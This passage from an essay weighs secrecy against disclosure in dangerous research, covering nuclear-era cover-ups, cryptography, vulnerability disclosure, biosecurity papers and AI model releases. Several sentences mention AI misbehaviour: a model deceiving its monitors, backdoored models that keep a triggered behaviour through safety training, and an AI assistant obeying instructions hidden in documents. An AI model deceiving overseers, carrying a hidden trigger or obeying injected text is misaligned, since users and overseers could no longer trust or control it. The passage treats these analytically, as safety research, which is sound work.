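The American government also hid errors and accidents. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, it exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb, would hardly react, but it produced a large amount of extra fuel. Few people had the clearance to check this assumption, though a larger group might not have questioned it either.

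Fallout landed on inhabited islands, including Rongelap Atoll, and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The US military moved 28 of its own men off a nearby atoll the next day and evacuated the Rongelap islanders the day after that. On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, announced that a "routine atomic test" had exposed some people to radioactivity and that all were well. Many of the islanders had already felt sick, and they soon developed burns and hair loss. The AEC could not sustain its account after the *Lucky Dragon* reached port three days later with 23 sick men, one of whom died that September.

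The AEC refused to tell the men's doctors what the fallout contained, because that could reveal how the bomb worked. The concern was justified: Japanese scientists found uranium-237 in the ash from the boat, and physicists inferred from it that much of the bomb's power came from splitting ordinary uranium. This is one of the rare cases in which hazard information gave away a method, but the refusal did not keep the secret for long, because the scientists had the ash.

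The AEC could have described the size of the contaminated area without revealing the bomb's design. It waited until February 1955 to announce that the fallout had endangered people across some 7,000 square miles. Until then, civil defence planners had no official warning that one bomb could endanger so large an area. The physicist Ralph Lapp had already published his own estimate, based partly on Japanese findings.

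### Radiation experiments on Americans

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how fast the body excretes it, so that they could set safe limits for workers. In 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate this and other experiments, and gave it access to classified files. Its *Final Report* (1995) covers about 4,000 radiation experiments that the federal government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that were unlikely to hurt anyone, and many appeared in medical journals. But the committee found almost no evidence that the plutonium patients knew what they were being injected with or had agreed to it.

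The committee also concluded that officials had kept some information about experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, and because they feared that a public outcry would harm their programmes. An AEC memo of April 1947 told staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Later that year, officials at Oak Ridge complained about papers on contaminated soil and water and on dangers to workers. "Every such release is reflected in an increase in insurance claims," they wrote. They proposed that the AEC's insurance branch review such papers before they were declassified.

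In the "Green Run" of December 1949, the Hanford plant deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine over eastern Washington state so that the US military could practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories from the air. The secrecy therefore began for a military reason, but residents first learned of the release in 1986, so the US government hid it for longer than the Soviet government hid Kyshtym.

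### Why hidden errors last

Compartmentalisation, which limits each cleared person to the part of a secret that their work requires, makes errors harder to find because people often need several facts to recognise a hazard. At Chernobyl, recognising the danger required knowing about the rod effect, the low number of rods in the core and the plan for the test. Suppose a programme has 200 engineers, and only someone who knows three particular facts can see a hazard. If half of the engineers know each fact, independently of the others, about 25 will know all three. If compartmentalisation reduces that share to a tenth, the chance that even one engineer knows all three is about 18%. In practice it may be lower, because the rules often give different facts to different teams.

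The people responsible for an error also tend to decide whether it stays secret. The Soviet weapons ministry investigated its own reactor, and the AEC decided whether to release papers that could help people sue it. The accident report that the Air Force withheld in the Reynolds case eventually became public, and it contained a good deal about poor maintenance and very little about secret equipment. These officials may have sincerely believed that they were protecting the country, but nobody without a stake in the outcome was checking whether they were right.

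### Does secrecy weaken institutions over time?

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness* makes the best-known case that secrecy helps hide errors. An engineer on a secret project who disagrees with the director can't appeal to outside experts, as one on an open project could, so technical disputes are more likely to end in favour of whoever has more power. Managers also don't have to justify their decisions to outsiders, which makes it easier to hide waste and failure. Kantrowitz thought that these habits spread and become normal, even among the people whose job is to notice the decline.

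Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work for a short time. When an open society adopts it in an emergency, scientists bring their old habits of criticism with them, and the emergency discourages them from abusing their position. This would explain how the Manhattan Project could be both secret and successful. On his account, the benefits of secrecy are visible early, while the harm builds up slowly and unnoticed. A government may therefore keep a programme secret long after secrecy has stopped being worthwhile.

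Kantrowitz offered few examples. It is fairly easy to believe that secrecy does harm, but his argument requires the harm to grow over time, which is much harder to show. Several American intelligence and defence organisations have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse, though larger budgets may have hidden a decline. Companies also develop most of their products in secret, and many do it well. But they have to sell those products to customers, whereas the value of a secret weapon may stay untested until a war.

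The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported on the American system in 1997. It described secrecy as a form of government regulation that determines what citizens may know rather than what they may do, usually through rules they can't see. It counted about three million people in government and industry who could classify information, and some 400,000 new top-secret items a year. Officials risked their careers if they classified too little but almost nothing if they classified too much. The commission wanted Congress to set the rules by law and officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. It also argued that people respect secrecy more when there is less of it, so cutting it back would protect the secrets that matter.

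### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme is the strongest evidence against a simple link between secrecy and accidents. Its designs have been secret since the programme began in the late 1940s. American warships have since accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years, and the Navy reports no reactor accident that harmed its crews or released a dangerous amount of radioactivity. Soviet submarine reactors were just as secret but far less safe. A coolant leak on the *K-19* in 1961 killed at least eight men within weeks, and an explosion during the refuelling of another submarine in 1985 killed ten.

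Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American programme, known as Naval Reactors, for more than thirty years. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so admirals who wanted their ships at sea could not easily overrule him. Naval Reactors was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it could not blame another agency for a fault. Its representatives in shipyards and laboratories reported directly to headquarters. Captains had to report problems with their reactors, and the programme passed the lessons on to other ships. The Soviet weapons ministry failed to share lessons in this way after the Leningrad accident. Examiners from outside each ship tested its crew, civilian experts with security clearance reviewed the reactor designs, and members of Congress regularly questioned Rickover.

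The safety record of the US Navy's reactor programme has flaws. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard. The inquiry thought that a burst pipe had probably flooded the engine room and led the reactor to shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. Naval Reactors then changed its procedures so crews could restart a reactor faster. The Navy kept most of the inquiry's records secret until a retired submarine captain sued for them, and began releasing them in 2020. Much of the evidence for the programme's safety also comes from the programme itself, although a serious accident in an American or Japanese port would have been hard to hide.

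After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the accident investigators studied Naval Reactors and recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. This is a group of engineers who can refuse to approve something unsafe and who don't answer to the managers in charge of the schedule. Like the ten reviewers in the bridge example, such a group can replace much of what openness provides, because its members have access and expertise, they can ask for any test, and someone has to act on what they find.

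A small group is worse at noticing assumptions that all its members share, and it can't replace the consent of the people at risk. An excellent safety authority inside the AEC might have predicted Castle Bravo's fallout correctly, but the Rongelap islanders would still have had no say in the test. Outsiders also can't easily tell a strong authority from a weak one, since the Soviet Union had a nuclear safety committee too.

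### Secret government tests of AI

Governments have begun to test frontier AI models before companies release them, and they don't have to do it in secret. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly published evaluations of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in June 2026 Trump administration officials told the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause its public reports while they put a new executive order on AI into effect.

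The order called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The framework was expected to set the rules for government access to models up to 30 days in advance (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). On 4 August officials showed it to a group of companies and said they would not publish it. The group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). According to Semafor, officials also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

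Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The tests of cyber abilities are classified, according to The Next Web, and publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models on the questions. The threshold that determines which models need testing is classified too. The framework as a whole is unclassified, but an official explained that the White House doesn't "broadcast" things to everyone just because they are unclassified. That isn't a security reason, and the Moynihan Commission wanted officials to have to justify this kind of decision.

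The secrecy may also make the testing less effective. Semafor reports an industry worry that companies that missed the briefings won't volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the framework excludes open models and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities that would bring a closed model within its scope. Outside experts could help with the definition if they could read it. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, calls the result a "black box".

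Government testers are separate from the companies whose models they test, whereas for most of its history the Soviet regulator was not separate from the industry it oversaw. But the government also uses these models and wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so it too has reasons to keep quiet about a bad result. A tester who finds that a model deceives its monitors may be able to tell only the company and a few officials.

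Naval Reactors succeeded while working in secret because it had the power to stop unsafe work, and because cleared outsiders and Congress checked what it did. The public can't tell whether the AI framework gives testers any such power, or who checks them. The White House could publish the rules on both without revealing any test questions.

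## What did cryptography and computer security learn about publishing weaknesses?

Cryptographers learned to publish their designs and keep only the keys secret, while computer security researchers learned to publish flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Their history is especially useful for judging secrecy because intelligence agencies and open researchers worked on the same problems at about the same time. Some of the secret work has since become public, so we can compare what each side knew and when.

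### Why cryptographers assume the enemy knows the design

A cipher uses a secret number, called a key, to turn a message into text that nobody can read without the key. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The best known, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

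A secret key is more practical to rely on than a secret design. An army that loses a key can switch to a new one the same day, but an army that depends on a secret design has to replace every machine if the design leaks. The strength of a key is also easier to judge. A key of 56 binary digits has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and each extra digit doubles the work of trying them all. Nobody can similarly calculate how long a design will stay secret.

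*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) accepts that hiding a good design can make an attacker's job harder, but objects to relying on secrecy because a designer can easily mistake a system that nobody has examined for a strong one. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't oblige anyone to publish, and intelligence agencies often design ciphers to stay secure if exposed, then keep them secret anyway.

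An AI model's weights are like a key in that the company can publish everything else and still control the model. But they are more like a secret design if they are stolen, because the company can't cheaply replace them and the thief's copy goes on working.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, so armies had to deliver enormous numbers of keys safely. James Ellis worked on this problem at CESG, the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that protected government communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls finding a 1944 report from the Bell telephone company about an odd way to protect a call. The listener added noise to the line and subtracted it at his own end, so an eavesdropper heard only the noise. The speaker needed no key because the listener did the encrypting.

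Ellis proved in 1970 that written messages could work in a similar way, though he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting the message requires the two primes, which are very hard to work out from the product.

Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. They publicly choose a base x and a modulus q, and in each calculation they keep only the remainder after dividing by q. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ. The other picks b and sends xᵇ. Each raises what they received to the power of their secret number, so both end up with xᵃᵇ. With x = 5, q = 23, a = 6 and b = 15, they send 8 and 19, and both calculate the key 2. An eavesdropper could work out the key in this example by hand, but not if the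 numbers were hundreds of digits long.

GCHQ kept all this secret, but American academics soon discovered the same methods independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a method closely related to Cocks's the following year. The secrecy gave the agencies a lead of three or four years. GCHQ did not disclose its own work until December 1997.

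The US National Security Agency (NSA), which knew of the British work, expected the publications to do serious damage. *Non-Secret Encryption*, by Bomgardner, quotes an NSA mathematician who warned in 1979 that "many dangers lie ahead" as the rest of the world learned about cryptography. But Bomgardner, who writes for the NSA's own history centre, concludes that the agency kept doing its job successfully, often with academics' help. Public-key methods now protect billions of online payments.

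Secrecy may also have kept GCHQ from seeing the uses of its discovery. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency found the mathematics but missed its importance. Soldiers communicate within a chain of command, so GCHQ had little reason to think about strangers who want to do business, or about digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Schneier goes too far in saying that the British did not see their discovery as a solution to the key distribution problem, since Ellis says he started from that problem. Ellis also deliberately left out applications, so his account can't show how much GCHQ used the idea. Schneier's point about signatures is more convincing. A small group of experts can make a discovery first and still miss most of its uses, because they all work for the same kind of customer.

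Ellis defended the secrecy, writing that most scientists gain by publishing but that cryptography is most valuable when opponents know as little as possible. He thought a closed community could be large enough to keep up the quality of its work, and his colleagues' success supports this view. But the secrecy was hard on them personally. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub and asked how he had come to invent the method. Ellis replied, "That is what you did." He died in November 1997, a few weeks before he was publicly credited.

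### The hidden strength of DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The cipher IBM developed became a US government standard in 1977, called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why the reasons were withheld. He had been on the IBM team, which knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

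The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way and studies how the results differ. DES mixes the message with the key by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match. If a and b are parts of two messages and k is part of the key, then:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. DES next passes the digits through scrambling tables. If a table usually turns a given difference into the same new difference, the attacker can predict a pattern through the whole cipher and use it to work out the key. IBM therefore chose tables in which any such prediction holds at most a quarter of the time. A pattern that runs through 20 tables holds at most (1/4)²⁰ of the time, or about once in a trillion, if we treat the tables as independent.

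After talking to the NSA, IBM decided to keep differential cryptanalysis secret, because it would work against many other ciphers and the United States wanted to keep that advantage. Researchers outside government developed the technique from 1988 onwards. Some of their first successes were against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir then applied it to DES, but needed about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice, far too many to be practical. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports that Coppersmith then told Biham and Shamir that IBM had kept the technique secret for 18 years.

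This is a better case for secrecy than GCHQ's. The secret lasted much longer, and DES users were protected all along without needing to know it. We can't say how much the United States gained, since the NSA has not published a list of the ciphers it broke this way. The harm fell on everyone who relied on other ciphers. NTT's designers did not know what to defend against, so their customers were exposed to anyone who did. An AI company that found a weakness common to all language models, and protected only its own, would leave its rivals' customers in the same position.

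Secrecy also made people trust DES less. Many suspected that the unexplained tables contained a trap door that would let the NSA read messages, though Coppersmith says their undisclosed purpose was to make the cipher stronger. Critics also complained, correctly, that a 56-bit key was too short. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days. Outsiders could judge the key length properly because it was public, but they could only guess at the purpose of the tables.

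The NSA also tried to influence what academics published. In 1977 one of its employees warned the organisers of a cryptography conference that some papers might break arms export rules, which caused an uproar. The two sides later agreed on voluntary review by a committee on which the NSA had a minority of the seats, and it asked for very few changes. This resembled the physicists' committee of 1940, but unlike the physicists, the cryptographers mostly did not withhold papers.

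### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen in. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, and each call would carry extra data that investigators could combine with that copy to decrypt the call. The NSA designed the cipher and classified it, along with the details of how the police access worked.

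Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, says in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA lent him a device containing a chip related to Clipper and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He found that a user could keep the strong encryption while making the police access useless. He sent the NSA a draft in April 1994, and his contacts there took it well. Some AT&T executives were less happy, because the company sold a Clipper telephone, but Bell Labs defended his right to publish. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page.

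The government replied, correctly, that the flaw did not put users' privacy at risk. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* adds that government researchers had known a determined user could disable police access, and had accepted this. If so, secrecy had kept a known limit of the policy from the people debating it. The public could not judge whether the system was worth the loss of privacy without knowing how easily criminals could evade it.

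Secrecy may have protected the cipher itself, which the NSA declassified in 1998. But to find and publish the flaw, Blaze needed only a working device, freedom to experiment and permission to publish, not access to the cipher. An outside laboratory could likewise have tested Theranos's device without seeing its design. Outside researchers could test an AI company's safeguards on the same terms, without seeing how it trained the model.

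Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because a database of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target for thieves and the system needed special hardware just as encryption was becoming almost free in software. Its failure did little harm to police work. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the latest official report when Blaze wrote, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence.

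### Why flaw reports have deadlines

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. In the 1980s people who found one usually told only the company that made the program. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, a coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which alerted the company and published the details once a fix was ready. A 2001 essay on the mailing list Information Security News explains that this arrangement put companies under no pressure to produce a fix, because CERT would not publish until there was one.

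Some researchers responded with full disclosure, publishing everything at once. This put pressure on companies but also armed attackers. In ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, the security expert Marcus Ranum complained that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who use other people's tools. In 2000 CERT settled on a compromise. It would normally publish a flaw after 45 days, whether or not the company had fixed it.

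In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw now usually tells the maker privately, sets a deadline, waits for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days under its *90+30 policy*. If the maker releases a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days so that people can install it, so a flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes then, though the maker can ask for 14 extra days if a fix is nearly ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90.

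Google's researchers had tried the same process without deadlines for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. By the start of 2020, makers were fixing 97.7% of the team's reports within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. These are Google's own figures, and they compare different flaws in different years, but the change is large. The obvious explanation is that companies can no longer ignore a private report without consequence, because their customers find out.

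Waiting is also dangerous, because attackers may find the flaw too. If they have a 1% chance of finding it each week, the chance that they will have found it is about 12% by the end of a 13-week deadline (1 − 0.99¹³) and 23% after 26 weeks. Google (2015) thought the real risk was higher for important software, since skilled attackers often already know about a flaw when Project Zero finds it. AI models that are good at finding flaws, some of which developers have released only to selected users, will probably raise the risk further.

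A fix can also be slow to reach users. The maker of a phone chip, for example, may repair its code months before phone companies pass the repair on. In July 2025 Project Zero therefore began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. The notice names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Like the registration of drug trials, it lets outsiders know that something exists before they can know what it is. Phone companies can then ask the chip maker about the fix, and anyone can see how long the fix takes.

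### When does publication help defenders more?

AI researchers have borrowed heavily from this history. When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, it called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. Its critics borrowed the argument that openness makes everyone safer. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that both sides were assuming too much, because a rule that works for software may not work for AI.

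Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication does little harm if attackers can't use the result, or if they would have found it themselves or learned it from each other anyway. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result, since everyone in a field could say that. They think researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

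Defenders may also have known about the weakness already, or be unable to use what they learn. If they can use it, publication helps only to the extent that people work on a fix, a good fix is possible, and it reaches the systems at risk. The last condition was a problem in 2003, when Blaze published a weakness in locks that share a master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following the customs of computer security, but locks can't be updated remotely, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

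A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Let a be the chance that attackers find a weakness on their own, and f the share of systems that people fix because of publication. Assume that attackers use whatever they know and that nobody fixes a secret weakness. The expected share of the possible harm is then a under secrecy and 1 − f under publication, so publication is better when a + f is greater than 1. If a is 0.4 and publication gets 90% of systems fixed, publication cuts the expected harm from 40% to 10%. If it gets only 20% fixed, the expected harm rises to 80%. But if attackers are 90% likely to find the weakness anyway, publication is slightly better even when only 20% of systems get fixed. Coordinated disclosure reduces the harm from publication because much of the fixing happens before attackers can read the details.

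### A software bug and a weakness in an AI model

Retraining often can't fully remove a weakness in an AI model. A developer can train the model to refuse known harmful requests, but requests in a different form may still work. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and found that standard safety training often left the behaviour in place. The experiment shows that retraining can fail, but not how common such faults are, because the researchers planted this one themselves. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to a weakness of this kind.

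| Question | Ordinary software bug | Weakness that retraining can't fully remove |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Often, if anyone can use the model |
| Can defenders use the knowledge? | Yes, they can usually trace the bug to particular lines of code | Partly, because they can block known examples but may not know the cause |
| Is there a fix? | Usually a complete one | Only a partial one, such as filters and monitoring |
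| Does the fix spread? | Yes, through updates, though sometimes slowly | At once if the company runs the model itself, but it can't force a fix on copies that people have downloaded |

The case for publishing full details is clearly weaker for the AI model, especially if its weights are public. It is weaker still if the attack works on people. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

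A deadline also loses some of its purpose if no fix is possible, because it can't force the company to make one. But customers can still act on a warning. A bank that learns its AI assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents can stop giving it access to accounts. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, treat what to release, when, and to whom as separate decisions. For a weakness without a fix, a developer could tell the public what kind of failure it is and how often the safeguards stop it, and give working examples only to other developers and trusted testers. This would help attackers somewhat, but much less than news of the atomic bomb helped the Soviets, because everyone already assumes that AI models have weaknesses.

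Shevlane and Dafoe consider only security in their framework, which leaves out the value of openness for science and for holding companies to account. They present their conclusions about AI as tentative.

### What AI developers could copy from security

Hall and colleagues are more optimistic about transparency. They want AI developers to publish what security engineers call a threat model, a statement of which dangers a system can withstand and which it can't. For example, a developer might say that its safeguards should stop a beginner with an ordinary account but not an expert who has stolen the weights. Readers could then tell whether a new attack contradicts the developer's claims or falls outside them. They also want developers to invite outside testing, arguing that most users can't judge the technology themselves and depend on experts who can examine it.

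Publishing a weakness can help even when nobody can fully fix it. Companies used to publish data about their customers after removing the names, and believed this made the data anonymous. From about 2000, researchers showed that they could identify people in such data, including data that AOL and Netflix had released. No method of removing names proved completely safe, but the published attacks made organisations more careful about releasing data and helped lead to a mathematical definition of privacy that engineers now use. These changes did not protect the people whose data was already public, which is a good reason to look for weaknesses before release.

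The evidence for the general argument is thinner. Its proponents acknowledge that much of what the security community knows about transparency is folklore, with few written records. They also warn against copying the community's procedures exactly, because a full description of an AI system includes its training data, which may be private, and the measures its developer optimises, which people can exploit once they know them.

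Coordinated disclosure has already worked for AI when a fix was available. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that they could extract a small part of some commercial models through their customer interfaces. They told the companies first, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper came out. Hall and colleagues cite the same work as an example of a developer telling researchers to leave out some findings. They also point out that many AI companies' terms of use forbid or discourage testing for flaws.

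In 2024 Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee suggested that developers should state what a model is for, and that an independent panel should settle disputes over whether a reported problem counts as a flaw. Such disputes arise because a company can say that a biased or dangerous answer is how the model is supposed to work, whereas a software bug is usually obvious once someone demonstrates it. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a standard reporting form, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a way to pass each report to every developer it may affect. The last proposal would help when several models share a weakness, since a private report to one company leaves it unfixed in the others. New laws require developers to report some incidents to governments, but an outsider can often report a flaw before it has caused an incident.

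Several AI companies now pay for reports of weaknesses in their models. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get past its safeguards on ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry with a single prompt. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Keeping the prompts secret is reasonable, because they would help people misuse the model. But the agreement also covered the fact that someone had succeeded, and it set no date for publication. This is close to how CERT worked before 2000, when the maker of a faulty program could take as long as it liked to fix it.

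## When results were withheld as too dangerous, was the judgement right?

Judging by later evidence, researchers who withheld results as too dangerous usually overestimated the danger. That doesn't mean they were all wrong to wait, since they could publish later but could not take back a published result. The physicists who censored themselves in 1940 were hiding methods from a known enemy, whereas the later decisions rested on guesses about what might go wrong. Outsiders could check some of these guesses quickly, but others only after years.

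### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. They admitted that they were worried about possible harm and had little evidence of it.

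The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines in 1976. Researchers then tested some of the feared hazards and found much less danger than they had expected. The NIH began loosening the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

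The scientists had overestimated the danger, but their mistake did little harm. They had stopped experiments rather than hidden results, so anyone could read their argument and dispute it. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided the fears were groundless and said so publicly.

Most of the people at Asilomar who decided when the research could resume wanted to conduct it themselves, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of local citizens studied them. The panel reached much the same answer as the scientists, letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. Its members had no careers at stake, so other residents had more reason to trust them.

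### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the two papers before publication. In December the board advised *Nature* and *Science* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

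The board feared that an accident or attack with such a virus could kill millions, and thought few people needed the full details. Many flu researchers disagreed. They argued that health officials in countries with infected poultry could use the details to watch for similar changes in wild viruses. They also doubted that redaction would work, because many people had already seen the manuscripts and Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

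In March 2012 the board read revised versions and reversed its decision, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that his virus was far less deadly in ferrets than many had thought. The government had also failed to find a quick, legal way to send the details only to those who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce this outcome.

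Both papers appeared within three months. Nobody has traced an outbreak to them, but that doesn't settle whether publishing them was right. If publication carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, we would still expect nothing to happen 99 times out of 100. The benefits are also hard to measure. Health agencies check virus samples for the changes the papers described, but scientists disagree about how much warning this gives.

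The board was independent of the researchers and the journals, explained its advice publicly, and reversed that advice when it learned more. But its original advice depended on giving the details to vetted readers, and nobody had built a system to do that in advance.

### Botulinum type H

Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, each of which works against particular types of toxin. In October 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health announced an eighth type, H, from an infant with botulism. It was the first new type in four decades, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, and none of the antitoxins the team tested, including the US Army's, had worked against it.

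The team consulted government officials and then published its findings without the toxin's gene sequence. Journals normally expect authors to release such sequences, but the team wanted to wait until an effective antitoxin existed. If the tests were right, this was a reasonable decision, because the sequence could have helped someone make a poison that had no treatment.

But withholding the sequence also made it harder to check whether the tests were right. Specialists could normally have compared the new gene with the known ones within days. Without the sequence they needed the bacterium, which few laboratories may legally keep. *Genomes, neurotoxins and biology of Clostridium botulinum Group I and Group II*, a review of the field, listed seven confirmed types and a type H that "remains to be verified".

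Other researchers eventually obtained the strain and sequenced the gene themselves, and it turned out to be a hybrid of two known types. In June 2015 a team led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* also describes later work in which existing research antitoxins neutralised it. The Californian team had noticed a real difference, since the antitoxins work less efficiently against the hybrid than against the standard toxins, but its main reason for secrecy was wrong.

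The team had promised to release the sequence once there was an effective antitoxin. One already existed when the team announced the discovery, but nobody knew this for another 20 months. If the team had given the sequence and the strain to two or three other secure laboratories before the announcement, those laboratories could have repeated the antitoxin tests without telling the public anything dangerous.

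Whether secrecy is the better choice can depend on the speed of such a check. Suppose a result has a 30% chance of being truly dangerous, in which case publishing it would do 100 units of harm. If it is harmless, each month of secrecy does 5 units of harm by holding up research. Publishing at once has an expected harm of 0.3 × 100, or 30. Withholding the result until somebody checks it, t months later, has an expected harm of 0.7 × 5 × t, or 3.5t, so secrecy is better if the check takes less than about eight and a half months. The expected harm is 10.5 if the check takes three months and 70 if it takes 20.

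### GPT-2

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could continue a short piece of text in fairly convincing prose. In February 2019 the company released a small version with 117 million parameters but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that some researchers appreciated the caution, while others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI".

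OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, gave selected partners early access to the biggest ones, and published the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also learned that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, that its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and that people found the text believable. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of about 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for a version half the size, so by that measure the last step of the release added little danger.

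The restrictions can explain little of the lack of misuse, because in August two Brown University graduates published their own model the same size as GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Another programmer, Connor Leahy, also copied GPT-2 but withheld his version to encourage responsible habits. Crootof notes that several other groups followed OpenAI's example and held back their larger models.

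OpenAI seems to have overestimated the harm GPT-2 would do, but outsiders could test that judgement without waiting for OpenAI to admit it. They had a small version to experiment with from the first day, and they knew enough about the method to build a large one. The staged release also let OpenAI look for misuse before releasing each larger version.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It offered access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, on condition that they use the model for defence. It also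 published the system card, the first time it had published one for a model without a general release.

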